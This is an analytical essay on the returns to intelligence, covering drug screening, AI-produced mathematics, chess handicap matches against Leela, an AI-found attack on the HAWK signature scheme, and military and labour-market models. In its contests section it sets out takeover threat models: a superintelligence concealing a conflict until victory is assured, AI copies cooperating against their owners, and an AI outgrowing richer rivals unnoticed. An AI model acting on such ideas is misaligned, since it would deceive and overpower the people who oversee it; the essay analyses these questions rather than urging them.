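The client who could commission twenty cheap designs had a good chance of getting one as good as a brilliant designer's. In research, how well many ordinary ideas can substitute for a brilliant researcher's depends on how the value of ideas varies. If it follows a bell curve, the best of 100 ideas is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean (a standard deviation measures typical spread). The second column of the table shows how slowly this figure grows with the number of ideas. The third column assumes heavy-tailed payoffs, in which extreme values are much more common. There, the chance that an idea is worth more than x is 1/x², so one idea in 100 is worth more than 10, and one in 10,000 more than 100.

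| Number of ideas | Best idea on a bell curve, in standard deviations | Best idea with heavy-tailed payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 18 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 177 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 1,772 |

If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, having more ideas improves the best one only slowly. When a thinker's ideas are one standard deviation better on average, the best of 10,000 is as good as the best of an ordinary thinker's million. A thinker with the ordinary average but twice the spread needs only about 100 ideas to match that. So a mind that has more terrible ideas and more excellent ones could be worth thousands of reliable minds, as long as it can discard the terrible ideas with little effort.

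When the value of ideas is heavy-tailed, every hundredfold increase in their number makes the best one ten times as valuable, so adding copies of an ordinary mind keeps improving the best idea. Better thinking still helps, but doubling the value of every idea has the same effect as having four times as many. Research is probably closer to this case, because a few drugs and patents earn far more than the rest. But the growth can't continue forever, since no heart drug can be worth more than a complete cure for heart disease.

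### Predicting which drugs will work

These figures assume that somebody can recognise the best idea, which drug developers usually can't. They screen large numbers of molecules with laboratory tests, for instance on cells or animals, and the results only partly match what happens in patients. If test scores and real outcomes follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.5, the molecule with the best score is on average only half as far above average as its score suggests.

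A small improvement in prediction can help more than cheaper screening that covers ten times as many molecules, and almost as much as screening that covers a hundred times as many. If the correlation between predicted and true values is 0.5, the top scorer among 10,000 molecules is really 1.9 standard deviations above average. Screening 100,000 molecules raises this to 2.2, and screening a million raises it to 2.4. Improving the correlation to 0.6, with the original 10,000 molecules, raises it to 2.3.

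Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, reached this conclusion with a more detailed model, in which candidates must pass one or more screening thresholds and then a final test that represents approval. Over much of the range they examined, raising the correlation by 0.1 increased the share of selected candidates that succeed by more than screening ten times as many candidates did. When the correlation was very low, extra screening hardly helped.

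The paper also compares sequences of four screening steps when one candidate in ten is good enough. If every correlation is 0.9, developers screen 22 candidates for each success, and 9% of the candidates they select fail. If every correlation is 0.3, they screen about 739 candidates for each success, and 52% of the candidates they select fail.

Scannell and Bosley tried to explain why drugs became more expensive to develop while the tools for developing them improved. Chemists became able to make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year during the 1980s and 1990s, and DNA sequencing has become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s. Yet the cost of research and development per new drug, after inflation, rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. Scannell and Bosley's hypothesis is that the laboratory models that predicted best led to good treatments, so researchers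 had little reason to keep using them and were left with the diseases for which no good model exists. This is hard to test because nobody knows how well most models predict.

If they are right, a superintelligence would add little by only proposing more molecules, but it would be very valuable if it could predict even slightly better which ones work in people. The information needed for that may already be scattered across millions of papers and old trial records, more than any person could read. Or it may exist only in patients whom nobody has studied yet, in which case the remaining error can't be reduced until somebody studies them.

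Finding out whether predictions had improved would also be slow. Telling a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.4 with the usual statistical confidence takes roughly 500 drugs with known results per method, if each method is tested on a separate set of drugs. A superintelligence could do part of this testing with old trials, but new kinds of drugs would have no past results to check against.

### Where genius adds most

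*Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) finds that a manager with only a few brilliant researchers usually shouldn't give them the hardest questions. In its economic model, questions lie along a line, with one known answer in the middle. Routine workers extrapolate from the known answer, and the value of their work falls steadily with distance from it until they can't answer usefully. Geniuses can work out the exact answer to any question, at a cost that rises with the square of that distance.

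The next table gives an example in which routine workers become useless at a distance of 0.25 and a genius's cost is twice the square of the distance. A free and exact answer is worth 1.

| Distance from what is known | Value from a routine worker | Value from a genius | What the genius adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.125 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.375 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
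| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A genius adds most at a distance of 0.25, the point where routine workers start to fail. Closer in, routine workers already do much of the job, and farther out, the genius's own costs offset more of the value. If those costs rise steeply enough, a genius adds most within the range that routine workers can handle. In medicine, this suggests giving the best diagnostician the patients whose cases are just beyond ordinary doctors before those with completely unknown diseases.

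Agrawal and colleagues then add an unlimited supply of AI geniuses. Human geniuses move to the farthest questions, where their advantage over AI is greatest, and AI takes over the rest. In the example, AI would take all of the routine workers' questions even if its costs were eight times a human genius's.

They assume that AI geniuses are never more efficient than human ones, so their results are about having more geniuses, not superintelligence. But their example can also show how much superintelligence would add. Routine workers alone produce an average of 0.25 per question. Enough human-level geniuses to answer every question would raise the average to 0.83, and a superintelligence that answered every question at no cost would raise it to 1. Its advantage over a human genius would be greatest for the most distant questions, at 0.50, compared with 0.12 at a distance of 0.25. In this example,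 most of the gain comes from having enough geniuses, but that would change if the line extended to questions too distant for any human to answer at a reasonable cost.

### Mathematics

In the model, a genius can get the right answer just by thinking, which is unrealistic for drugs but close to the truth in mathematics. Finding a proof needs no laboratory, and a computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased AI, covering 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the AI had attempted about 4,000 problems. It fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%, and 42% came with a complete proof in Lean. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the proofs.

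OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took an average of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a version of the company's chatbot that uses more computing than the ordinary one. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this cost only $100 to $1,000 per result.

The model made progress on about one problem in eleven, so knowing in advance which problems it could solve would have saved about ten attempts per result. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, that would have saved roughly $1,000 to $10,000 per result. A mathematician would charge more than that to choose the problems carefully, so it made sense to try thousands.

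The small amount of computation per result also suggests that the model didn't succeed just by working harder than people had. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Leech and colleagues estimate that a typical result took between 1 and 20 million tokens. A person speaking at a normal pace would need about 80 to 1,700 hours to say that much, or at most about a working year. Mathematicians had collectively spent far longer than that on the famous problems in the set, so the model's advantage on those problems probably came from better ideas or from knowing more mathematics than any one person. Many of the less famous problems, though, may have had little human attention.

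One of the most important results at least partly supports the second explanation. It rules out zeros of the Riemann zeta function in a quarter of the region where mathematicians could not exclude them before. These zeros determine how regularly prime numbers are spaced. The 199-page proof introduces a new technique but also relies on making two existing methods compatible. OpenAI says this result did not come from its standard procedure, so it may have taken much more than three hours of computing. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models, proved the Riemann hypothesis itself, the conjecture about exactly where those zeros lie.

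*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, and people who relied heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. Although people did part of the work, these solutions are strong evidence that theorem proving had a lot of headroom and that a shortage of thinking had been the main constraint.

The theorems' value is less clear. Leech and colleagues see no practical use for the zeta function result. It guarantees that some algorithms for testing whether a number is prime are always correct, but existing versions that rely on chance are already fast and almost never wrong. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knows of no direct practical implications of any of the 372 results, but he writes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that he has no doubt mathematicians who understood the new ideas could use them in many ways, some of practical value.

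A more basic objection is that the proofs may not be what mathematicians wanted. In a declaration that Tao (2026) posted in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, accepted that AI can solve major problems. But they described solving problems as a proxy for the real goal of conceptual understanding. People who solved a famous problem usually had to find a new idea first, and other mathematicians then spent years simplifying it and teaching it to students. If an AI produces the proof and nobody absorbs it, mathematicians may understand little more than before.

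This is the difference between a test score and a task outcome, and the medallists are right that the number of solved problems is a poor measure of understanding. But that doesn't mean understanding has to suffer. If each of the 722 papers takes a specialist a month to absorb, 360 specialists could absorb the whole release, about 60 years of work, in about two months. New results may soon arrive faster than specialists can absorb them, but AI could help by writing better explanations. *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), published by Proofs and Prompts, includes a reply from Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind. He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that the meaning of understanding has changed before. For instance, mathematicians accept the classification of finite simple groups, although its proof runs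 to thousands of pages and perhaps no single person fully understands it.

The objection also matters less for practical uses, because an engineer can use a faster algorithm without knowing why it works. Aaronson mentions that people could leave both understanding and applying the ideas to AI, though he would prefer to keep people at the centre.

### Why medicine is different

The model's success rate of one problem in eleven is close to the success rate of drugs in human trials, so an AI that was right about one drug in eleven would be no improvement on today's drug companies. A failed attempt at a proof wastes perhaps a few hundred dollars and hurts nobody. But if a drug company tested 4,000 candidates with the same success rate and each failure cost $50 million, the failures would cost about $180 billion, and many participants would have taken drugs that did nothing or harmed them.

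Medicine also has no equivalent of Lean, which can confirm a correct proof without waiting for anything to happen in the world. In mathematics, one success is therefore enough, and the failed attempts don't matter. An AI that listed 4,000 possible cancer drugs, including 372 that work, would have done something just as impressive, but doctors would still have to find out which 372, and they would learn most of the answers from patients years later.

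But the medallists' objection hardly applies to medicine. Patients mainly want to recover, so a drug that works is valuable even if nobody can explain it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before researchers worked out how it relieves pain.

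## Contests: what a lead in intelligence is worth against other advantages

In a contest, the result depends on the gap between the two sides. A lawyer wins a case only by doing better than the lawyer on the other side, whereas a drug works equally well whatever rival companies sell. A small gap can decide who gets everything, so a slight lead can be worth far more to the winner than to everyone else. If two companies race to patent the same drug and AI helps one of them finish a week earlier, that company could earn billions, while patients get the drug a week sooner.

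### The value of a lead

Chess has a good measure of such gaps. The Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, gives each player a rating based on past results. If one player is rated d points above another, her expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

Two equally rated players each have an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 200 Elo points raises the stronger player's expected score to 0.76, a lead of 400 to 0.91 and a lead of 800 to 0.99. The first 200 points add 0.26 to the expected score, while going from 400 to 800 adds 0.08.

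Even a small lead becomes decisive over enough games. If there are no draws, a player with a 50-point Elo lead wins 57% of single games but about 93% of 101-game matches. When the winner of the match takes the whole prize, a 50-point lead is worth nearly as much as an 800-point lead. But if the other player also improves by 50 points, the lead disappears and the prize is no bigger than before.

Against a fixed opponent, more intelligence soon stops improving results. According to *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*, the chess program Stockfish has a rating of about 3,700, more than 800 points above the human record of 2,882. It should already score 99% against the best human player in history, so even a perfect program could add only one percentage point. We need a harder contest, such as one in which the program starts with fewer pieces, to find out whether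 greater ability still helps.

### Chess with a handicap

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal, an amateur with a rating of about 1,100, describes playing Stockfish at various handicaps. By the Elo formula, titotal's chance of winning a normal game is about one in 1.3 million. When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal lost only one game in ten, by avoiding big mistakes and exchanging pieces whenever possible. Exchanges increased titotal's proportional advantage. By the usual count, in which a pawn is worth 1 and a queen 9, titotal began with 39 points of material against 30, and exchanging all the knights and bishops would leave 27 against 18. titotal won about half the games when Stockfish gave up two bishops, and about one in fifty when it gave up a rook.

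Stockfish's developers built it for games that start level, so these results understate what a program could do when it starts behind. Leela Chess Zero, another chess program, has versions made for handicap games. These versions choose the trickiest move instead of the strongest one and avoid exchanging pieces, according to a post in the forum thread *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*.

This specialisation made a large difference. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) describes two matches in which the program started without a knight against elite grandmasters whose ratings were almost identical to each other. In March 2024 David Navara beat an early version with six wins, two losses and two draws. In December Awonder Liang played a version trained for handicaps and had one win, six losses and seven draws. The program had gained about 280 points in nine months by the Elo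 formula, although two short matches give only a rough estimate.

The table shows further results from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), its *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), and the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025). The time listed is what the human had for the whole game, plus the seconds added after each move. Leela played quickly in every case.

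| Leela starts without | Human's time | Opponents | Games | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | 3 min + 2 s | Fabiano Caruana, then world number two | 9 | 94% |
| A knight | 60 min + 30 s | Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster rated 2,473 | 8 | 44% |
| A rook | mostly 3 min + 2 s | Grandmasters in the world top 50, average rating 2,714 | 59 | 75% |
| A rook | 90 min + 30 s | Strong club players and masters, average rating 2,166 | 31 | 71% |
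| A queen, with the human giving up a knight | 3 min + 1 s | Jeffery Xiong, rated over 2,700 at fast chess | 34 | 41% |
| A queen | 1 min | Online players rated over 3,000 at one-minute chess | 446 | 81% |

The online ratings in the last row are much higher than official ratings. Xiong was the only player to beat Leela overall at his handicap and time limit, after masters and grandmasters had played more than 400 games.

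An opponent's thinking time matters about as much as the pieces Leela gives up. Caruana, with three minutes, lost almost every game, while Benjamin, with an hour, narrowly won his match despite a much lower rating. When Leela started without a rook, it performed like a player rated 2,909 in fast games and 2,321 in slow ones, so the extra time was worth about 600 rating points to its opponents. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that a slow match would be fair against a human rated about 2,400 if Leela starts without a rook, or about 2,600 if it starts without a knight.

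Some of the online results probably overstate Leela's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people stop playing or move to a smaller advantage once they start winning consistently, and that people copy Leela's fast pace and play worse than usual. These problems matter less in the Jerusalem games, which were played at real boards with prize money. In those games, no player who started a rook ahead beat Leela with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by Stockfish, and some lost with 90–92%.

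An earlier forecast shows how easy it is to misjudge how far intelligence can make up for fewer resources. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* gave the program AlphaZero a rating of about 3,500, valued a pawn at about 200 points, and concluded that a grandmaster should reliably crush AlphaZero if it started without its queen. If a queen is worth nine pawns, AlphaZero's rating would drop to about 1,700. But by late 2025, a person needed to be near international master level, roughly 2,400, to break even at fast chess against Leela without its queen. The forecast still holds for the best players if they have a little more time. In early 2025, they could beat Leela without its queen when they had two minutes for the game instead of one.

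The value of extra pieces also depends on who has them. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who helps run the Leela handicap project, as saying that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master, 600 to a player rated 1,800 and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. The knight adds little for the child, who will soon lose a piece by mistake anyway. Similarly, a large army is worth much less to a commander who doesn't know how to use it.

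### How far chess can stand for the world

titotal concludes that people could defeat a far more intelligent AI if they had enough of an advantage in resources. This must be true for some size of advantage, but chess can't tell us what size. A chess player can't build another queen, hide a rook or persuade the other side's bishop to defect. titotal agrees that secrets, betrayal and new technology would all favour the more intelligent side. On the other hand, the imbalance in resources could be much greater than in chess, for instance if all the world's armies opposed an AI that relied on people for its electricity. A reader of the post replied that a superintelligence would not let people discover that there was a fight until it had already made sure of winning.

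Chess also involves almost no luck. If a coin toss decided half of all games, a player with an 800-point lead would win about 75% of them instead of 99%, and a player with a 200-point lead would win 63% instead of 76%. Wars and elections probably involve a good deal of luck, although a clever enough player may be able to avoid situations that depend on it.

Chess also allows more practice than war does. The Leela handicap programs had played more than a million games against people by December 2025, and their developers could see what worked and adjust them. A war can't be repeated in this way. An AI could practise in a simulation, but its plans would then be only as good as the simulation's model of the enemy.

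The weaker side in a real conflict may also need only a draw, as is often true of a country that wants to keep its independence or a company that wants to keep its customers. Participants in the queen-for-knight challenge found draws fairly easy to get, because Leela usually accepted a repetition of moves when it was still far behind.

But the most important difference may be that the organisers banned help from other chess programs. A person who was a rook ahead and copied Stockfish's moves would beat Leela almost every time. The results in the table therefore show what intelligence is worth against people who have no AI of their own.

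### Does power come from individual intelligence?

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, argue that people with AI tools are the right opponents to consider. They imagine two competing firms, one run entirely by AI and the other by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. They expect the AI engineers to be very valuable and the AI chief executive to add much less. A firm's distant future depends on so many unpredictable people that an elaborate plan soon stops being better than a simple one.

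Weather forecasters face the same problem, and it is a good reason to doubt that superintelligence would win through brilliant twenty-year plans. It is a weaker reason to doubt that superintelligence would have an advantage in leadership generally. Even if nobody can see more than a year ahead, a chief executive who revises the plan every hour has an advantage over one who revises it every month. A human chief executive could ask an AI adviser for hourly revisions, but would then either follow them without much thought or slow the firm down by reviewing them.

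Grace argues that accumulated technology also makes people powerful, as does cooperating in large numbers. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average American today who can order drinks from across the ocean. Among people living at the same time, money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty also bring power, and Grace sees little sign that intelligence usually outweighs them. Apart from figures on earnings, her evidence is mostly informal, such as the observations that elephants do not rule gnats and that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world.

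The comparison of Alice and Bob shows that inherited knowledge can be worth more than the difference between an average person and a genius. But it has little bearing on a superintelligence that starts with Bob's knowledge, as AI trained on the internet largely does. Grace accepts this. She guesses that AI will be better than people at both absorbing human knowledge and coordinating, in which case her point about the source of human power may make little difference.

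Her stronger point is that much of a person's power comes from what other people allow. An AI may have no right to own property, earn wages or vote, and its owners may keep whatever it earns. Lack of trust can also outweigh greater ability. Suppose an AI manager would earn a firm $1.2 million a year and a human manager $1 million, but the firm sees a 3% chance that the AI will do $10 million of damage. The expected loss is $300,000, which makes the human the better choice by $100,000.

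Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, mostly avoid this dispute. They expect developers to keep building more capable systems, and argue that at some point these will be capable enough to overpower humanity. They don't claim that an AI slightly more capable than a person could do so. They expect development to continue partly because competition makes tasks harder. For instance, an election is harder to win when the opposing campaign uses powerful AI.

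This answers the claim that AI just above the human level would be harmless, but it doesn't show how much intelligence would be enough. The level needed also rises over time, because people can use earlier AI systems to protect themselves. Jenner and Treutlein think there is a lot of headroom in taking over the world, but they give little argument for it and expect most of their readers to agree.

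AI also has advantages that no human genius has. A developer can copy it, and the copies can exchange information much faster than people can talk. A commenter on Grace's essay argued that two AIs working together would therefore outperform a human working with an AI. Copies might also cooperate more easily than strangers do, since they have the same training. But they also share weaknesses, so a trick that fools one copy will probably fool all of them. Whether they would cooperate against their owners depends on their goals as well as their abilities.

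Another reply to Grace is that a more intelligent competitor will gain resources faster and eventually overtake a richer one. How long this takes depends on the difference in growth rates. If an AI starts with $1 million and earns 30% a year, while its rivals start with $1 trillion and earn 5%, it catches up after about 65 years. If it doubles its money every year, it catches up after about 21 years. Both estimates assume that the rivals don't notice, copy its methods or rent an equally capable AI. As long as AI is for sale, the richest competitors can usually buy the most intelligence, so the same competitor will often have both advantages.

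### Security

Attackers have an advantage in computer security because they can succeed by finding a single flaw. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a digital signature method designed to withstand quantum computers. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard, and experts had been examining it for two years. The Hacker News (2026) reports that HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the method from the standards competition on 29 July.

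The attack roughly halves the size of the blocks in the main calculation needed to forge signatures, and the difficulty of that calculation grows exponentially with block size. Suppose a code takes 2¹²⁸ steps to break. A thousand machines that each do a billion steps a second would need about ten billion billion years. A better method that halved the exponent to 64 would cut that to about seven months. A single idea can therefore help an attacker more than any realistic amount of extra computing.

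This makes HAWK one of the clearest cases in which better thinking defeated a strong defence. But the defenders benefited, because Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack, which kept a weak method from becoming a standard. *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), from Leiden University, one of the institutions that developed HAWK, describes the method as experimental, and no production system was at risk. The same attack would have been disastrous if a criminal had found it after banks had adopted HAWK.

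The balance between attack and defence depends on who searches first and how easily the defender can make repairs. If a company has 100 separate programs and an attacker has a 1% chance of finding a serious flaw in each, the attacker has a 63% chance of finding at least one. If AI triples the chance for each program, the attacker's overall chance rises to 95%. But if the company first uses the same AI to find and fix nine tenths of those flaws, the attacker's overall chance falls to 26%, well below the 63% before either side had AI.

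Defenders may do even better in the long run. Barak and Edelman expect AI to help people write far more software that is mathematically proven to be secure. Such a proof holds against an attacker of any intelligence, as long as it covers everything the attacker can do. But it can't stop an employee from giving away a password, and many organisations are slow to replace old systems.

### Courts and markets

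Grace imagines incredible AI prosecutors facing incredible AI defence lawyers, with much the same results as before. In a lawsuit over $1 million between equally good lawyers, each side can expect $500,000. If an AI gives one side the equivalent of a 200-point lead, that side's expected share rises to $760,000, so it would pay up to $260,000 for the AI. Once the other side buys the same AI, each side's expected share returns to $500,000. If each paid $50,000 for the AI, together they are $100,000 worse off, but neither can safely give it up unless the other does too.

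The public can still gain when both sides improve, even if neither has a lead. Better arguments may help judges reach the right verdict more often, and if AI lawyers cost less than human ones, people who can't now afford a lawyer could defend their rights.

Whether competition between firms benefits other people depends on how the firms compete. If two carmakers use AI to design safer cars, fewer people die in accidents, even though each firm may keep the same share of the market. But if two trading firms use AI to react to the same news a millisecond sooner, the faster one takes profit from the other and almost nobody else benefits. An economy that used much of its new intelligence for this second kind of competition would get little richer, even if the AI was very profitable for the firm that had it first.

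### War

War is a contest of both planning and production, and recent studies disagree about which AI will affect more. *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the American system of military staffs, modelled on Napoleon's, is too slow. AI can combine intelligence reports and recommend actions, which cuts the time for some decisions from days to minutes. An OpenAI paper on international security also lists planning and coordination among the AI capabilities most important to statecraft, along with faster scientific discovery and better awareness of events.

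The handicap games support the idea that AI's advantage is largest when people must decide quickly. A quick decision could save a ship under missile attack. But faster planning won't get a division ready to attack any sooner if the bottleneck is moving its tanks and fuel.

A report from the research organisation RAND (Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues, 2026) puts more weight on quantity. It examines how AI could change four military competitions: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and attack against defence in cyberspace. ScienceBlog illustrates the report's central finding with 950 cheap drones that defeat a force of individually better ones once AI has removed the shortage of human brainpower. This would count against the Western preference for small numbers of very expensive weapons.

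A model that the engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War shows why numbers matter so much. Let A and B be the numbers of drones on each side, and a and b the rates at which each drone destroys enemy drones. Then A falls at the rate bB and B falls at the rate aA, so aA² − bB² stays constant during the battle. Each side's strength is therefore the effectiveness of its drones times the square of their number, and the stronger side wins. A force of 100 drones would need to be about 90 times as effective per drone to match 950 cheap ones.

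The same model can estimate the value of planning. If 100 drones fight 140 equally good ones all at once, they lose, and about 98 of the enemy's drones survive. If a better planner catches the enemy in two separate groups of 70, the 100 drones destroy the first group with about 71 left, then the second with about 14 left. In general, a force that can fight an equally good enemy split into n equal groups, one group at a time, can beat an army up to √n times its size. To defeat 950 drones with 100 equally good ones, the planner would have to catch the enemy in at least 91 separate groups. This seems unlikely against any competent opponent, and even less likely if the opponent also has a capable AI planner.

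In this model, planning can overcome a moderate disadvantage in numbers, but production decides the war if the disadvantage is large. The model leaves out surprise, supplies, morale and much else, and RAND calls its assessment preliminary. The model also treats production as separate from intelligence, even though such large swarms are made practical by cheap AI pilots, which need to be competent but not superhuman.

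Superintelligence could matter more by inventing weapons that make the enemy's numbers irrelevant, as the atomic bomb did. Even then, the weaker side may be able to force a stalemate. A country with nuclear missiles on hidden submarines can deter a more capable enemy by threatening to retaliate. That threat would remain even if AI helped the enemy win every conventional battle, but it might disappear if the AI could reliably find every submarine. A lead in military AI could therefore have modest value for years and then enormous value after a single discovery.

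## Evidence from abler people and stronger AI models

Psychologists have compared more and less capable employees for about a century, and firms can now compare weaker and stronger AI models. Both comparisons measure how much results improve with ability within the existing range, but nobody can yet observe what a superintelligence would achieve at ordinary work.

### Cognitive ability at work

Researchers usually give employees a cognitive test and compare their scores with their job performance, most often as rated by a supervisor. For years the standard estimate of the correlation was 0.51, from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022) that such estimates were much too high, and put the correlation at 0.31. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General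 Cognitive Ability* (2023) reports only 0.22 for data from this century.

Much of the disagreement is about one statistical correction. Employers hire only some applicants, so scores vary less among employees than among applicants, which lowers the measured correlation between scores and job performance. Analysts therefore adjust the raw correlation upward. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* reports that studies before the 1970s found raw correlations of about 0.2 to 0.3, and that Schmidt and Hunter's corrections for this and other problems roughly doubled them.

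The right adjustment depends on how the employer chose people. If a company hired the top half of applicants on the same test, its employees' scores vary only 60% as much as the applicants' did, and a raw correlation of 0.25 becomes about 0.40. But in many studies, companies had hired people another way, such as by interview, and tested them later. Sackett and colleagues calculate that employees' scores then usually vary at least 90% as much as applicants' scores would, so 0.25 becomes at most about 0.28. They think earlier reviews applied the large correction to many studies that needed the small one. Other psychologists still argue that the new correction is too small.

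A correlation of 0.31 means that an employee who scores one standard deviation higher on the test performs on average 0.31 standard deviations better. How much extra output that represents depends on how much output varies between employees. In 1990, Hunter, Schmidt and Michael Judiesch estimated that the standard deviation of output was about 19% of the average in simple jobs, 32% in moderately complex ones and 48% in the most complex ones. They treated sales jobs separately because output varies even more there. Multiplying these figures by the three correlations gives the table's estimates of how much more an employee produces for each extra standard deviation of ability.

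| Complexity of the job | Standard deviation of output | Extra output if the correlation is 0.51 | If it is 0.31 | If it is 0.22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19% | 10% | 6% | 4% |
| Medium | 32% | 16% | 10% | 7% |
| High | 48% | 24% | 15% | 11% |

Replacing an average person with someone who outscores about 84% of people, a difference of one standard deviation, therefore adds perhaps 15% to output in a complex job, a useful but modest gain. The calculation is crude because it treats supervisors' ratings as measures of output and uses the same correlation for every kind of job. *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria* (Salgado and Moscoso, 2019) used 630 samples of workers and found that the correlation depends on the job's complexity. If it is higher in complex jobs, as psychologists generally find, the rows should differ by more than they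 do.

Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay from the time of GPT-4, suggests that complexity matters because complex work has several layers, and small advantages in each layer multiply. A programmer whose plan has twice as many steps as necessary, and who takes twice as long over each step, needs four times as long for the whole project. Similarly, someone who is 20% better at each of five layers gets 2.5 times as much done. The essay leaves open whether a superintelligence would be three times or a thousand times as productive as people at developing AI. The multiple would be nearer three if progress mostly requires a lot of routine work, and nearer a thousand if people regularly miss breakthroughs that the available data would allow.

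### The most capable people

Studies of ordinary jobs include few people of exceptional ability, so they could miss how much such ability improves results. In 2008 the economists Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier published a model of the market for chief executives in which the largest firms hire the most talented executives, because the same percentage improvement is worth more money in a larger firm. From how pay varies with firm size, they estimated that replacing the 250th most talented chief executive with the most talented one would raise the firm's value by only 0.016%, even though the most talented earns more than six times as much as the 250th.

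For a firm worth $25 billion, 0.016% is $4 million, and for a firm worth $500 billion it is $80 million, so a very small difference in results can justify a very large difference in pay. A huge company might pay a fortune for an AI that ran it slightly better than any person could, so a high price wouldn't show that the AI was much better. However, Gabaix and Landier inferred talent from pay and did not observe firms swapping executives. If boards can't recognise the best executives, talent could matter much more than pay suggests.

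A study of Swedish men seems to show a plateau more directly. In 2023 the sociologists Marc Keuschnigg, Arnout van de Rijt and Thijs Bol compared the earnings of about 59,000 men with their scores on Sweden's cognitive test for military conscripts. Average scores rose strongly with earnings up to about €60,000 a year. Above that they levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean, and the top 1% of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them.

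The Swedish results are weaker evidence of diminishing returns than they look, because they show how able high earners are rather than how much able people earn. Suppose a company has 9,000 ordinary employees and 1,000 very able ones. One in ten of the ordinary employees and four in ten of the very able ones reach a senior grade, and the company then promotes one senior employee in twenty to executive by lottery. Very able people make up 31% of both the senior staff and the executives, so average ability doesn't rise between the two grades. But a very able employee is still four times as likely as an ordinary one to become an executive. The results do suggest that luck, family background or other traits largely determine who moves from a good salary to an enormous one.

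The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in the United States in 1971, gives the best evidence against a plateau. Its researchers gave children under 13 a university entrance test designed for people about five years older, because the test could distinguish between children who would all get top marks on an ordinary school test. In 2013 Harrison Kell, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow reported on 320 participants who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000. By age 38, 44% of them had doctorates, compared with about 2% of Americans. Other reports from the study found that, within the top 1%, people in the highest quarter later produced more patents and scientific publications than those in the lowest quarter, even among people with similar degrees.

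Extra ability therefore seems to keep helping in science well beyond the point at which the average ability of Swedish earners levels off. This may be because the studies measured different outcomes, and a patent depends more on solving a hard technical problem than a high salary does. But patents, doctorates and publications aren't the same as useful discoveries. If the number of doctoral places is fixed, extra ability may also help one person get a doctorate in place of another without increasing the total.

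### Beyond the human range

To apply these results to a superintelligence, we would have to guess how output changes with ability from a small part of the curve. The next table shows three possible curves. Each adds 15% to output for the first standard deviation of ability, as estimated above for complex jobs. One then levels off toward a maximum gain of 60%, one continues in a straight line, and one multiplies output by 1.15 for each further standard deviation.

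| Standard deviations above average | Gain if returns level off | Gain on a straight line | Gain if returns compound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 26% | 30% | 32% |
| 3 | 35% | 45% | 52% |
| 10 | 57% | 150% | 305% |

At two standard deviations above average, the three curves differ by only six percentage points, while the output of individual workers in complex jobs varies by about 48%. Only about one person in 740 scores more than three standard deviations above average, so few studies include enough of them to tell the curves apart. At ten standard deviations, however, a worker would be about 1.6 times as productive as average under one curve and four times as productive under another.

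It isn't clear what ten standard deviations would mean, because the unit describes how much people differ from each other. If ability follows a bell curve, the most capable of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived would be only about 6.7 standard deviations above average, and a test can't measure a score that nobody could get.

Studies of people also can't detect returns to ability that begin above the human level. Every mathematician who tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis before 2026 failed, so a study of mathematicians would have found no relationship between ability and success at proving it. Levent Alpöge then proved it in November 2026 with help from Anthropic's internal models.

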